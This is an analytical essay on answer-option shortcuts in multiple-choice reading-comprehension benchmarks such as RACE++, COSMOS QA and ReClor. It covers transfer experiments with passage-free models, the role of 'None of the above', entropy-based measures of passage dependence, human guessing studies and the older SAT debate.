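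Pang and colleagues marked about half of QuALITY's questions as hard, meaning that most workers got them wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. On the hard half, the two DeBERTa models and RoBERTa-base scored about five points less after training on RACE than after training on QuALITY, while on the other half the difference was two points or less. People in a hurry tend to choose whatever sounds plausible, so the hard half probably contains more questions where the plausible option is wrong. Training on QuALITY might prepare a model for such questions in a way that training on RACE would not.

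In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) compared RACE with their own dataset, OneStopQA, which has 486 questions about paragraphs from Guardian articles. Its wrong options follow a fixed scheme meant to make guessing harder. When given the passage, RoBERTa-large trained only on RACE scored 85.6% on OneStopQA and 82.9% on RACE. Further training on OneStopQA raised the OneStopQA score only to 86.0%, so the ability to answer from the passage had carried over almost completely.

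Without the passage, RoBERTa scored 47.1% on RACE and 37.2% on OneStopQA, even though the second figure includes some training on OneStopQA questions. A system trained on RACE alone would probably have done no better. With the passage, RoBERTa kept its accuracy on OneStopQA, but without it, its margin over chance was much smaller than on RACE. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of reading ability carrying over better than shortcuts.

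### Why the same transfer looked weak in 2019

Huang and colleagues tested transfer from RACE when they published COSMOS QA. BERT-large, trained on RACE and tested on COSMOS QA with passages in both, scored 42.0% on the development set and 42.5% on the test set. BERT trained on COSMOS QA scored 66.2% on the development set, so the transferred model retained 41% of the above-chance accuracy. Three years later, ELECTRA retained 76% with full input. Without passages in training or testing, ELECTRA scored 12 points higher than the transferred BERT-large had with them.

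Liusie and colleagues trained on the larger RACE++ and combined three copies of their model, but these details are unlikely to explain a 28-point difference in full-input accuracy. The main difference between the experiments was the pretrained model. ELECTRA may have brought more knowledge of everyday life to COSMOS QA than BERT did. It may also have learned rules from RACE++ that were less tied to exam questions. Huang and colleagues did not train BERT on RACE without passages and test it on COSMOS QA, so we can't tell how far its shortcuts would have carried over.

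Huang and colleagues also trained BERT on SWAG, which seems closer in subject to COSMOS QA. SWAG tests common sense by asking a model to choose what happens next in an everyday scene. After this training, BERT scored only 28.9% on COSMOS QA, much less than after training on RACE. They attributed this to the format, because COSMOS QA and RACE both require a model to relate a passage, a question and an option. BERT thus seems to have benefited more from practice with the form of a reading test than from practice with everyday events. The same may be true of systems that aren't given the passage, since they still have to relate an option to a question.

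Berzak and colleagues found a similar contrast between older and newer models on OneStopQA. The score of the Stanford Attentive Reader, which predates large-scale pretraining of language models, fell from 42.8% on RACE to 30.2% on OneStopQA, while RoBERTa-large's score did not fall. But in *LogiQA (2020)*, which introduced another dataset of logical reasoning questions, RoBERTa trained on RACE performed close to random guessing on the new questions, even when it was given the passages. Further training on LogiQA improved the model, but it still did no better than one trained on LogiQA alone.

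## Does the carry-over come from the options alone or from question and options together?

The passage-free system that scored 54.0% on COSMOS QA could have used clues in the options, the question or both. In an appendix, Liusie and colleagues repeated the transfer test with the options alone. After training on RACE++, the options-only system scored 21.4% on COSMOS QA, worse than guessing. On ReClor, however, the question made almost no difference. Systems trained on RACE++ scored 34.0% without it and 34.8% with it.

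The appendix also covers a system given the passage and options but no question. The table shows accuracy for all three kinds of reduced input, and chance is 25% for each.

| Trained on | Tested on | Options only | Options and question | Options and passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | RACE++ | 41.8 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| RACE++ | COSMOS QA | 21.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| RACE++ | ReClor | 34.0 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
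| COSMOS QA | RACE++ | 30.0 | 38.7 | 52.4 |
| COSMOS QA | COSMOS QA | 57.4 | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| COSMOS QA | ReClor | 25.2 | 27.8 | 40.4 |
| ReClor | RACE++ | 26.1 | 31.3 | 39.8 |
| ReClor | COSMOS QA | 18.3 | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| ReClor | ReClor | 49.0 | 51.8 | 68.4 |

### What the question adds

One COSMOS QA item asks what would happen if a mother could not find a daycare centre. The options are that she would try to find a babysitter, that she would take the baby to work, that she would leave the baby alone at home, and "None of the above choices". The babysitter is the right answer, and most people would choose it from the question alone. An options-only system is not given the question, and without it, the statement that a woman would try to find a babysitter is neither likely nor unlikely.

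Adding the question raised the score on COSMOS QA by 11 points for systems trained on COSMOS QA, but by 33 points for systems trained on RACE++. A system trained on COSMOS QA can partly make up for the missing question by learning what right answers in that dataset usually look like. A system trained on RACE++ has learned what right answers look like in exams from China, and that did not help with COSMOS QA's questions about blogs.

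The 33 points do not measure how much of the passage-free system's skill comes from the question, because the two systems were trained separately. The options-only system had to rely on the options' wording and content. The passage-free system could predict many right answers from how well they fit the question, so it may have relied less on wording and may not have learned the patterns that pulled the options-only system below chance.

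The retained share compares a transferred system with one trained on the test dataset. For transfer from RACE++ to COSMOS QA, it was 67% when systems saw the question and options but −11% when they saw only the options. From RACE++ to ReClor, the options-only share was 38%, about the same as with the question. The options-only system trained on COSMOS QA had a share of 30% on RACE++ but only 1% on ReClor, where it got 126 of 500 questions right, compared with 125 expected from random guessing. The options-only system trained on ReClor had a share of 6% on RACE++, a margin so small that random guessing would match it about one time in thirty.

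The COSMOS QA system scored 30.0% on RACE++, more than eight standard errors above chance. Si and colleagues got a similar score, 29%, on RACE by always choosing the longest option. Right answers are slightly longer on average in COSMOS QA too, so a mild preference for longer options might account for much of this transfer, although nobody has checked which options the system chose.

### The passage without the question

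On COSMOS QA, the system trained on RACE++ did about as well with the passage and no question (54.6%) as with the question and no passage (54.0%). On RACE++ itself, it scored 11 points higher with the passage than with the question. One reason may be that a system trained on RACE++ learns to look for the option that the passage supports, while Huang and colleagues report that the passage does not state the right answer in more than 83% of COSMOS QA items. The wrong options also reuse words from the passage, which would mislead a system that matches words.

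This was the only one of the six transfers in which the retained share was higher with the question (67%) than with the passage (55%). From COSMOS QA to RACE++, the share was 42% with the question and 63% with the passage, and it was also higher with the passage in the other four transfers.

A system trained on COSMOS QA lost only 5.5 points when it had the passage but not the question. Huang and colleagues, who saw a similarly small loss with BERT, explained that the questions are of a few general types, so a model can often guess the question from the passage and options. The system trained on RACE++ lost 15.4 points on the same items. It had not been trained on COSMOS QA's typical questions, so it was probably worse at guessing the missing one.

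### Two scores below chance

Two options-only systems scored below chance (25%) on COSMOS QA. The one trained on RACE++ answered about 640 of the 2,985 questions correctly and the one trained on ReClor about 546, while random guessing would average 746. The standard error is 0.8 points, so these scores are about 4.5 and 8.5 standard errors below chance, and random guessing would score as low as the RACE++ system less than once in 100,000 attempts.

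The systems must therefore have learned to favour some feature that, on COSMOS QA, is more common in wrong options than in right ones.

Raina and colleagues did not retrain the options-only system, so it is unclear how stable the below-chance scores are. Another training run could give different scores, as it did for the passage-free system on ReClor.

### "None of the above"

A possible cause is the option "None of the above", which Huang and colleagues inserted as the right answer in 2,369 questions and as a wrong answer in 70% of the rest. When they added it as a wrong answer, they replaced the distractor that seemed easiest to rule out.

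To find the easiest wrong option, Huang and colleagues trained three versions of BERT to judge how likely each option was to follow from the passage, from the question, or from both together. They added the three scores and replaced the option with the lowest total. This removed many distractors that a reader could have dismissed from the question alone. But the replacement option is nearly always wrong, and a system can learn this without seeing any question.

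The option appears in about 72% of all questions and is right in about 7%. The table shows how two simple strategies would score. One avoids the option and guesses among the rest. The other always chooses it where it appears and guesses elsewhere.

| Role of "None of the above" | Questions | Share of dataset | Score if avoided | Score if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 9,966 | 28.0% | 25% | 25% |
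| Wrong option | 23,253 | 65.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Right answer | 2,369 | 6.7% | 0% | 100% |
| All questions | 35,588 | 100% | 28.8% | 13.7% |

The overall scores are averages weighted by the shares in the third column. The avoiding strategy scores 0.280 × 25% + 0.653 × 33.3% + 0.067 × 0%, or about 29%. The other strategy scores 0.280 × 25% + 0.653 × 0% + 0.067 × 100%, or about 14%.

Liusie and colleagues tested on the development set, where the option is right slightly more often, in 8.7% of questions. If it also appears as a wrong option in 70% of the other questions, the two strategies would score about 28% and 16%, respectively.

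The option appears in about 18,000 COSMOS QA training questions, enough for a system trained on them to learn that it is usually wrong. That alone would explain only about 3 of the 32 points by which the options-only system beat chance on its own dataset, so most of that margin must come from other cues.

The option "None of the above choices" could reduce accuracy more in transfer. An options-only system gives it the same score in every question and chooses it whenever the other three options all score lower. Training on COSMOS QA sets that score at a sensible level, but training on RACE++ or ReClor is unlikely to. If the score happens to be high, the system will wrongly choose this option in thousands of questions.

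Suppose a system chooses the option in a fraction f of the questions where it appears, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy on the development set would be about

accuracy = 28.2% − 12.6% × f

When f is one quarter, this gives the usual 25%. The system trained on RACE++ would have to choose "None of the above" a little over half the time to score 21.4%, and the one trained on ReClor would have to choose it nearly four-fifths of the time to score 18.3%. This option alone could produce either score.

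The passage-free system trained on RACE++ probably chose "None of the above" less often. If it had chosen that option in just over half of the questions where it appears, its accuracy could have been at most about 62%, even if it got every other question right. It scored 54.0%, so it would have had to make very few mistakes on the other questions. When the question is also part of the input, "None of the above" no longer has a fixed score, and an option that fits the question well can more easily score higher.

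Liusie and colleagues do not test this explanation or report which options their systems chose. Counting how often the transferred systems chose "None of the above" would settle whether it caused the low scores. Another simple check would be to score them separately on the questions without that option, where the deficit should disappear if the explanation is correct.

There is reason to doubt this explanation, because it fits RACE better than ReClor. RACE contains options such as "all of the above" and "both A and B", as *EMBRACE* notes, and a system that had learned to favour these might also favour "None of the above". In ReClor, right answers are slightly longer than wrong ones, so a system that had learned to prefer length would tend to reject such a short option. Another possible explanation is that the instruction to fill wrong options with words from the passage may have made them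 more specific, and specific detail could be a sign of a right answer in exams.

Language models, which see the question and all the options at once, tend to choose "None of the above" too rarely. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, but changed little when it replaced a wrong one. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, most of the models it tested chose it less than half the time.

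The BERT-based model that Huang and colleagues trained on COSMOS QA may also have been biased against choosing "None of the above". Of 100 mistakes they examined, 14 were on questions where that was the right answer. This implies an error rate of about half on such questions, compared with about a third overall, though 14 cases are too few for a precise figure.

These results show that systems often avoid "None of the above", whereas the explanation for the below-chance scores depends on systems choosing it too often. Training affects this preference. Tam and colleagues compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on questions that included the option with one trained on questions without it. The first model was more accurate where the option was right (49.5% against 28.5%) and less accurate where it was wrong (55.0% against 64.1%), because it chose the option more readily in both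 cases.

### What question and options reveal together

Exam writers have long known that some clues lie in the options alone and others in how the options relate to the question. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (2024) uses a list of 19 common flaws in multiple-choice items. Some can be seen without the question, such as a right answer that is longer and more detailed than the other options. Other flaws appear only with the question, such as a right answer that repeats a word from the question that no distractor contains, or options that do not fit the question grammatically.

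In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for these 19 flaws in 12 benchmarks, which did not include RACE++, COSMOS QA or ReClor. The five most common flaws included implausible distractors and grammatical mismatches between question and options. Clues that depend on how an option fits the question are evidently not limited to one group of writers.

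The simplest such clue is a mismatch of type, as when "David" is offered as a possible name for a sister. *EMBRACE* excluded questions from its difficulty ratings if three options were of one type and the fourth of another, because a student might find the answer from that alone. But the audit found inconsistent options in only 55 of 3,424 high-school questions, so they can explain little of the passage-free system's 57.3% score on RACE++.

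Grammar can reveal the answer when the question is a sentence with a gap. For example, a gap after "an" rules out any option that starts with a consonant sound. RACE++ has many gap questions, but most questions in COSMOS QA are complete questions, such as why something happened or what may happen next, so grammatical fit is unlikely to explain much of the transfer between them.

A sense of which causes and effects are likely is a better candidate for what carries over. In a sample of 500 COSMOS QA questions, Huang and colleagues classed 27% as asking about the causes or effects of an event, 16% about motives and 13% about reactions. RACE has some similar questions. Of the 1,181 high-school questions that *EMBRACE* rated for difficulty, more than 120 asked for a reason. A system that learns from such questions which reasons sound sensible could use the same judgement on a COSMOS QA question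 about a blogger's daycare problem.

However, seeing the question could help even a system with no knowledge of the world. If writers tend to repeat a word from the question in the right answer, a system must see the question to exploit this habit but needs no knowledge of the subject. Comparing options-only and passage-free systems cannot separate the effect of this habit from that of world knowledge.

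It may also understate how much the options reveal about the answer, because ELECTRA cannot compare them to identify the odd one out or detect parts of one option that recur in the others. Language models that receive all the options together may make such comparisons. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that preferences for individual options did not fully explain how well such models answer from the options alone.

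### Why the question adds little on ReClor

On ReClor, including the question raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.8 points (4 to 14 of the 500 test questions), whichever dataset the system was trained on and whether or not it had the passage. On the other two datasets, it raised accuracy by 5 to 33 points. The difference between 34.0% and 34.8% for the systems trained on RACE++ is four questions, much less than the change Raina and colleagues got by retraining.

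The likely reason is ReClor's stock questions, as Yu and colleagues suggested. In one example, the question asks for the flaw in an argument. One option is that the argument "takes a sufficient condition for a state of affairs to be a necessary condition", and the other three describe different errors. All four options fit the question equally well and already make clear that it asks about a flaw. A reader needs the argument to tell which error its author made.

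The same is true of questions that ask what would strengthen or weaken an argument, which make up about a fifth of the test set. Without the argument, a system cannot tell whether an option strengthens or weakens it, so knowing which one the question asks for helps little.

The options-only system trained on RACE++ got 170 of the 500 ReClor questions right, 45 more than expected from guessing and well beyond sampling error. The one trained on COSMOS QA did no better than guessing. RACE++ and ReClor both come mainly from exams, and their writers may share habits that the online workers who wrote COSMOS QA do not. For example, an exam writer can make a statement wrong by exaggerating it. In one item that Yu and colleagues work through, a distractor says that a teaching method "invariably" succeeds, while the right answer makes a claim about "some children". A system could learn from RACE++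 to avoid options containing words like "invariably", but Liusie and colleagues did not examine which words their systems relied on.

The term "answer-option shortcut" thus covers both the system's preferences among the options alone and what it learned about how options fit questions, and the two transfer differently. What it learned about fit carried over from RACE++ to COSMOS QA, where its preferences among the options alone were counterproductive. On ReClor, those preferences accounted for nearly all of the small advantage that carried over.

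## Which questions can be answered without the passage, and can people answer the same ones?

Test designers need to know which questions a system can answer without the passage, because replacing a few bad questions is easier than rewriting a whole exam. An average score does not identify those questions, so Liusie and colleagues examined the probabilities that their passage-free system gave to the four options of each question. They then asked people to answer the questions on which the system was most and least certain.

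### How many options remain open

To summarise the four probabilities in one number, Liusie and colleagues started from their entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. The effective number of options is two to the power of the entropy:

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + p_3 log₂ p_3 + p_4 log₂ p_4)

effective number of options = 2^H

If every option has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits and the effective number is 4. If one option has all the probability, the entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1.

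If a model gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, the first option contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.360 bits to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332 bits. The entropy is therefore 1.357 bits, and the effective number of options is 2^1.357, or 2.56. In the example about Mina's sister, where each woman's name had a probability of about 33% and David less than 2%, the effective number is 3.2, slightly above three because David's probability is not zero.

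The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a low number shows only that the model gives one option a high probability, and that option may be wrong. The number is a useful warning only if the model's probabilities are realistic, so that options given a high probability are usually correct.

At first, the system's probabilities for its chosen options were slightly too high, averaging about five points above its accuracy both with and without the passage. Liusie and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides every option's score by the same number T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With T = 1.5, the probabilities in the example above change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to about 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the effective number of options rises from 2.56 to 3.3. The highest-scoring option stays the same,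 so accuracy doesn't change. Liusie and colleagues chose the T at which the average probability of the chosen option equalled the accuracy.

This guarantees realistic probabilities only on average, so a system could still be too certain about some questions and not certain enough about others. But when Liusie and colleagues grouped the questions by effective number of options, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as that number rose, so the system's certainty was a good guide to whether it was right.

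The language model Llama 2 needed a much larger correction. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) describes a similar check in which Llama 2 and GPT-4 judged single answer options as true or false, with and without the text. Llama 2 was so inclined to answer "true" that the researchers set the threshold for accepting that answer at a probability of 0.995 with the text and 0.985 without it.

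On RACE++, the passage-free system had an effective number close to one for many questions. For others the number was between two and three, which Liusie and colleagues interpret as a sign that the question alone rules out some poor distractors. That is possible, but the model can also produce a number in this range by favouring one option without ruling out any of the others, as in the example with an effective number of 2.56. On COSMOS QA, the questions were spread fairly evenly over the whole range. On ReClor, most were towards the upper end, as one would expect if its stock questions contain little information about the answer.

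### How much the passage adds

The effective number of options shows how certain a system is without the passage, but not how much the passage would help. For that, Liusie and colleagues subtracted the entropy of the full-input system from the entropy of the passage-free system on the same question:

information from the passage ≈ H(without passage) − H(with passage)

They call this an approximation of the mutual information between the answer and the passage, given the question and options. If the four options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 without the passage, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 with it, the entropy falls from 1.36 to 0.24 bits, so the passage adds about 1.1 bits. With four options, it can add at most 2 bits.

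Mutual information cannot be negative, but the estimate was negative for a small fraction of questions. Liusie and colleagues explain that the two systems only approximate the true probabilities. Even perfect systems could give a negative value for a single question, because mutual information is an average over all the passages that might accompany the question, and a particular passage can make a reader less certain, for instance by describing an exception to what usually happens. The passage-free system did badly on the questions with negative values, which Liusie and colleagues attribute to passages that conflict with general knowledge.

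The measure can also give a good question a low value. If the passage-free system gives 97% to a plausible wrong option and the full-input system gives 97% to the right one, both entropies are 0.24 bits and their difference is zero, even though the passage changed the answer. A question that neither system can answer also gets a value near zero, because both remain uncertain. A low value is therefore a weaker sign of a bad question than a correct passage-free answer with a low effective number of options.

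High values are easier to interpret. Liusie and colleagues found that as the estimated information rose, the full-input system became more accurate and the passage-free system less accurate. They suggest that questions with high values are candidates for good comprehension questions, though they note that questions can have other faults that neither measure detects.

### What three graduate students could answer

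To test whether the measures apply to people, Liusie and colleagues selected the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and the 100 with the highest. Three volunteer graduate students answered them independently without the passages. The students also answered the 50 questions with the highest estimated information from the passage and the 50 with the lowest, first without the passage and then with it. The questions were in mixed order, and the test took each student about two hours.

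| Questions | What the figures show | Students | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest entropy | Accuracy without the passage | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 with the highest entropy | Accuracy without the passage | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| 50 with the most information from the passage | Gain from the passage | 69.3 points | 68.0 points |
| 50 with the least information from the passage | Gain from the passage | 24.7 points | 3.3 points |

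The text of the paper gives slightly different gains for the students, 71 and 22 points, but the pattern is the same.

The students nearly always answered correctly when the system's predictions were certain, but they did little better than guessing on the questions where its predictions were most uncertain. On those questions, they gave about 95 correct answers out of 300, compared with 75 expected by chance. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because all three students answered the same 100 questions.

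The agreement was weaker on the questions where the passage seemed to add least. The system gained only three points from the passage on these questions, while the students gained almost 25. The system may have answered some of them from cues the students didn't notice. It may have been unable to answer others even with the passage, though a good reader could. The gains alone don't distinguish these cases.

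The questions the system answered with near certainty include "What is Google used mainly for?", where the right option is searching for information and one of the others is "Commanding the gateway". Most adults could answer that without the passage. In another, the reader has to choose the word closest in meaning to "scorched" in line 6 from burned, cut, enlarged and bent. A graduate student probably knows the word, but a pupil learning English might have to work it out from line 6, which is presumably what the question is meant to test.

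Liusie and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were highly educated and that an exam may assume its candidates lack certain knowledge. The 91.7% therefore doesn't show how many of these questions the intended candidates could answer.

The test also covered only questions at the extremes. If they came from the RACE++ test set, as the rest of the analysis suggests, each group of 100 was less than 2% of the set's 5,642 questions. The result shows that both the system and people can easily answer some questions without the passage, but not how much they agree on ordinary questions.

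### What crowd workers could answer

Berzak and colleagues tested people on ordinary questions from RACE and OneStopQA. They recruited crowd workers through Prolific and showed them the questions and options without the passages. Each worker began with two practice questions, and the researchers excluded anyone who got either wrong. The worker then guessed the answers to two questions from each dataset and received a bonus for each correct guess. The experiment had 1,296 question-passage pairs, half from each dataset, and three workers answered each one.

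The workers guessed about 39% of the RACE answers and 32% of the OneStopQA answers correctly, compared with 47.1% and 37.2% for RoBERTa-large without the passage. People and the model both beat chance and did better on RACE. These averages don't show whether they answered the same questions correctly.

Berzak and colleagues also report how often the workers and RoBERTa were both right. If their successes were independent, the expected share would be the product of the two accuracies, which is 0.471 × 0.393 = 0.185 for RACE and 0.372 × 0.319 = 0.119 for OneStopQA.

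| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa right | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| Workers right | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| Both right, if successes were unrelated | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| Both right, as reported | 18% | 12% |

RoBERTa and the workers guessed the same answers correctly no more often than they would have if their successes were unrelated. On RACE, the figures imply that workers were right on about 38% of the questions RoBERTa got right and 40% of those it got wrong.

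Guessing lowers the overlap, but not enough to explain this result. Suppose RoBERTa and the workers each got some answers right without guessing and picked the rest at random. To reach their scores on RACE, RoBERTa would need to get 29% of the questions right without guessing, and the workers 19%. If the workers' 19% were all among RoBERTa's 29%, both would be right on about 26% of the questions, including lucky guesses. The reported figure is 18%.

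The calculation is approximate because people answered only a sample of the test questions, and Berzak and colleagues do not specify how they counted a question that some workers got right and others got wrong. With 648 RACE questions, the overlap also has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A weak connection is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

Other details suggest that people and RoBERTa guessed differently. The workers did better on RACE's middle-school questions (42.8%) than on its high-school questions (37.8%), while RoBERTa scored about the same on both (46.4% and 47.3%). In OneStopQA, one of the three distractors is plausible but has no support in the passage. Workers chose it 27.5% of the time, more than either of the other distractors, and RoBERTa chose it 23.9% of the time. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people relied more on general knowledge, which this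 distractor often appeals to, while RoBERTa had learned statistical patterns from its training questions that people would find hard to notice.

### How both results can be true

The way the researchers chose the questions may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. The students could answer the questions that were easy for ELECTRA, while the workers' successes were unrelated to RoBERTa's. But a group of questions as small as the students' would barely affect the overlap in a whole test. Suppose that 1.8% of RACE's questions were as easy as the students' 100 easiest, with people scoring 92% and the model 99%, and that successes on all the other questions were unrelated. If the overall accuracies stayed the same, the expected overlap would rise only from 18.5% to 19.0%, which is too small a change for an experiment with 648 questions to detect.

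Choosing questions by certainty also removes most of those a model answered correctly by chance. On many of the questions RoBERTa answered correctly, it may have given the right option only a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas ELECTRA gave one option a much higher probability than the rest on the 100 questions with the lowest entropy. People are more likely to choose the same option as a model on such questions than on one where the model gave the right option a probability of 30% and the others a little less.

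This may not be the whole explanation. ELECTRA answered many more than 100 questions with certainty, and if people could answer most of those too, the questions that both got right should clearly outnumber those expected if their successes were unrelated. RoBERTa may have been less able than ELECTRA to use the general knowledge that people use, since its score without the passage was ten points lower, though ELECTRA's score was on the larger RACE++.

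The Prolific workers were also less accurate than the undergraduate and postgraduate students whom Berzak and colleagues tested in their laboratory. With the passages, the workers answered about 75% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 85% for the students. Some workers probably read less carefully or knew less, which would have weakened any connection with the model's answers. Faulty questions would also weaken it, and for 18% of the RACE questions, all three workers who judged them with the passage said there was no single right answer.

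A better comparison would give the same people questions from across the model's full range of certainty and measure how their accuracy changes with the model's certainty. Liusie and colleagues left out the middle of the range, and Berzak and colleagues did not sort the questions by certainty.

Models can also share cues that people don't see. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), language models wrote multiple-choice questions and other models answered them. The researchers guessed the answers to 340 of these questions in what they considered the most rational way, and scored much lower than all the models. Because models wrote the questions, the models answering them may have had an advantage that they would lack on an exam written by teachers. Still, a model's success without the passage doesn't show that people would succeed too.

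### The dispute over the SAT

Educational researchers argued about such guessing long before these experiments, much of it on the SAT, an American college admission test. Its reading questions had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right on average. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) reported two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance when the passages were missing.

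A 1991 Roanoke Times editorial, *READING PART/ GUESSERS MAY DO OK ON SAT TEST*, reports that Katz's students scored 38% on the test then in use and 43% on the version planned for 1994. A later paper by Katz and Lautenschlager found 36% and 43%, according to the *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) from FairTest, a group critical of the test.

Expressing each score as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score allows comparison with four-option tests. The later figures become 20% for the old SAT and 29% for the new one. The Prolific workers reached 19% on RACE and 9% on OneStopQA. The SAT, though professionally written, was no harder to guess than RACE, at least for college students.

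Katz told the student newspaper The Red and Black (1990) that at least 67 of 100 SAT reading questions were flawed, because test takers could do much better than chance on them without the passage. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later study of the new version, also reports that over 60% of questions were flawed. A question could count as flawed even if most people got it wrong. If the 67 questions were among the 100 on which students averaged 38%, and students scored at chance on the other 33, they would have averaged about 47% on the flawed ones.

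#### Clues from the other questions

SAT candidates saw several questions about the same passage, so one question could reveal something about the answer to another. ELECTRA and the Prolific workers lacked this information. Powers and Wilson (1993) of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which constructed the SAT, studied this in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave verbally able students at eight schools sets of questions without the passages, then asked how the students had chosen their answers. The most common strategies, which also worked better than the others, were to look for consistency with the other questions and to reconstruct the theme of the missing passage from the whole set.

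Viadero (1994), reporting on the study in *Testing Column*, puts the number of students at 350. Without the passages, they did better than chance but worse than 10,000 others who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Because the 350 students had good verbal skills, the comparison may understate how much the passages helped.

In 1991, Katz and two colleagues tried to remove these clues by mixing up the order of the questions. According to FairTest, students given the mixed questions did not score significantly lower than those given the usual order, and both groups beat chance. But in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, two other ETS researchers, Freedle and Kostin (1996), reanalysed earlier studies, added new data, and found that people guessed a larger share of the answers correctly when they saw more questions about the same passage.

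These findings are compatible if some clues lie in individual questions and others appear only when a candidate combines several questions. A test that shows one question at a time, like ELECTRA's, detects only the first kind, so it may miss questions that a candidate could answer using the rest of the exam.

#### Does guessing measure verbal ability?

Katz and colleagues found that students who did well without the passages tended to have higher SAT verbal scores. Among questions about the same passage, those that were harder without it also tended to be harder for ordinary candidates, who had the passage. They concluded that scores on the reading test depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

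The correlation does not show what those factors are. Someone with a large vocabulary and good reasoning skills may be better both at reading a passage and at guessing answers without it. Familiarity with multiple-choice tests could also raise both scores, and Katz told The Red and Black that success depended on testing skills. Freedle and Kostin preferred an explanation closer to reading, arguing that people look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage. They found that an item's difficulty with the passage was more closely related to its difficulty without it when people saw more related questions.

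Freedle and Kostin's earlier reply to Katz, *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), focused on what makes questions difficult when candidates have the passage. They tried to predict the difficulty of reading questions from 65 variables, 46 about the passage and 19 about the question. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, an answer from Katz's side, the passage variables sometimes accounted for more than 50% of the variation in difficulty, while the question variables accounted for little.

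Sorrells and Britton (1997), in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, add that only one of eight significant predictors described the question alone. The other seven described the passage or its overlap with the question and options, such as shared words. Freedle and Kostin concluded that candidates must have used the passages and probably did not rely on guessing strategies in a real exam. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a group of 46 variables has more chances to predict difficulty than a group of 19.

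Even if Freedle and Kostin were right, Katz's students had shown that many questions could be answered without the passage. The two sides were partly studying different things, one what candidates can do without a passage and the other what they do when they have one. Similarly, in experiments on natural language inference, models mostly used the premise even when they could have predicted the label without it.

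People also disagreed about what counts as reading. Nancy Burton of ETS told The Red and Black that reading the questions itself indicated reading skill. Lawrence Hecht, a scientist at the College Board, which runs the SAT, argued similarly in the Roanoke Times that comprehension includes the wording of the questions and answers. On that view, a student who reconstructs a missing passage from its questions shows a skill the test should reward. The argument is less convincing for a question like the one about Google, which a candidate can answer without reconstructing any of the passage.

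## Does transfer rule out dataset bias?

The system that scored 54.0% on COSMOS QA without seeing the passages had trained only on RACE++. Liusie and colleagues concluded from results like this that dataset bias is not the whole explanation and that the systems use "a skill, unrelated to comprehension". The score is strong evidence against a bias found only in RACE++, but much weaker evidence of a skill, because two datasets can have the same bias.

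### The argument step by step

The case against dataset-specific bias has two premises:

1. After training only on RACE++, the system answered far more COSMOS QA questions correctly than a guesser would.
2. A pattern that marks right answers only in RACE++ cannot help on COSMOS QA.

Therefore, something other than patterns specific to RACE++ must have helped the system. The score is too far above chance to be luck, and patterns specific to RACE++ by definition don't help on another dataset. If a habit of Chinese exam writers also marked the right answers to questions about blogs, even by coincidence, it would not be specific to RACE++.

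The conclusion that the system has a skill also depends on the assumption that whatever helps on both datasets is a skill. Liusie and colleagues do not defend this assumption, and it is false if the writers of the two datasets shared a habit. A system could learn that habit from exam questions and apply it to questions about blogs without any knowledge of the world.

A simple sum shows how much the scores leave open. A passage-free system trained on COSMOS QA itself beat chance by 43.5 points, and the one trained on RACE++ beat it by 29.0. Suppose that the sources of this success simply add up, with d points from patterns specific to COSMOS QA, s from shared bias and k from skill or knowledge:

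d + s + k = 43.5

s + k = 29.0

Subtracting gives d = 14.5, but s and k could have any values that add up to 29, so the transfer could be all skill, all shared bias or any mixture. The value of d is also approximate, because the system trained on RACE++ may have lost points by relying on patterns from exam questions that lead to wrong answers on COSMOS QA.

The result also doesn't show how the system trained on COSMOS QA reached its own score. It may have used the dataset's quirks even on questions that a more general rule would have answered. Huang and colleagues took the development and test questions from a group of their best writers and put all remaining questions in the training set. If the training set includes other questions by those writers, the system could have learned the writers' habits.

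### A test from computer vision

Computer vision researchers were using transfer to look for dataset bias a decade earlier. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier on each of six photo collections to find images containing a car, then tested every classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above the others. Each test had 50 images with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5%.

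The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own collections and 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros took this drop as a sign of bias. All the collections were supposed to represent the same visual world, so a classifier that had learned what cars look like should have found them in any collection.

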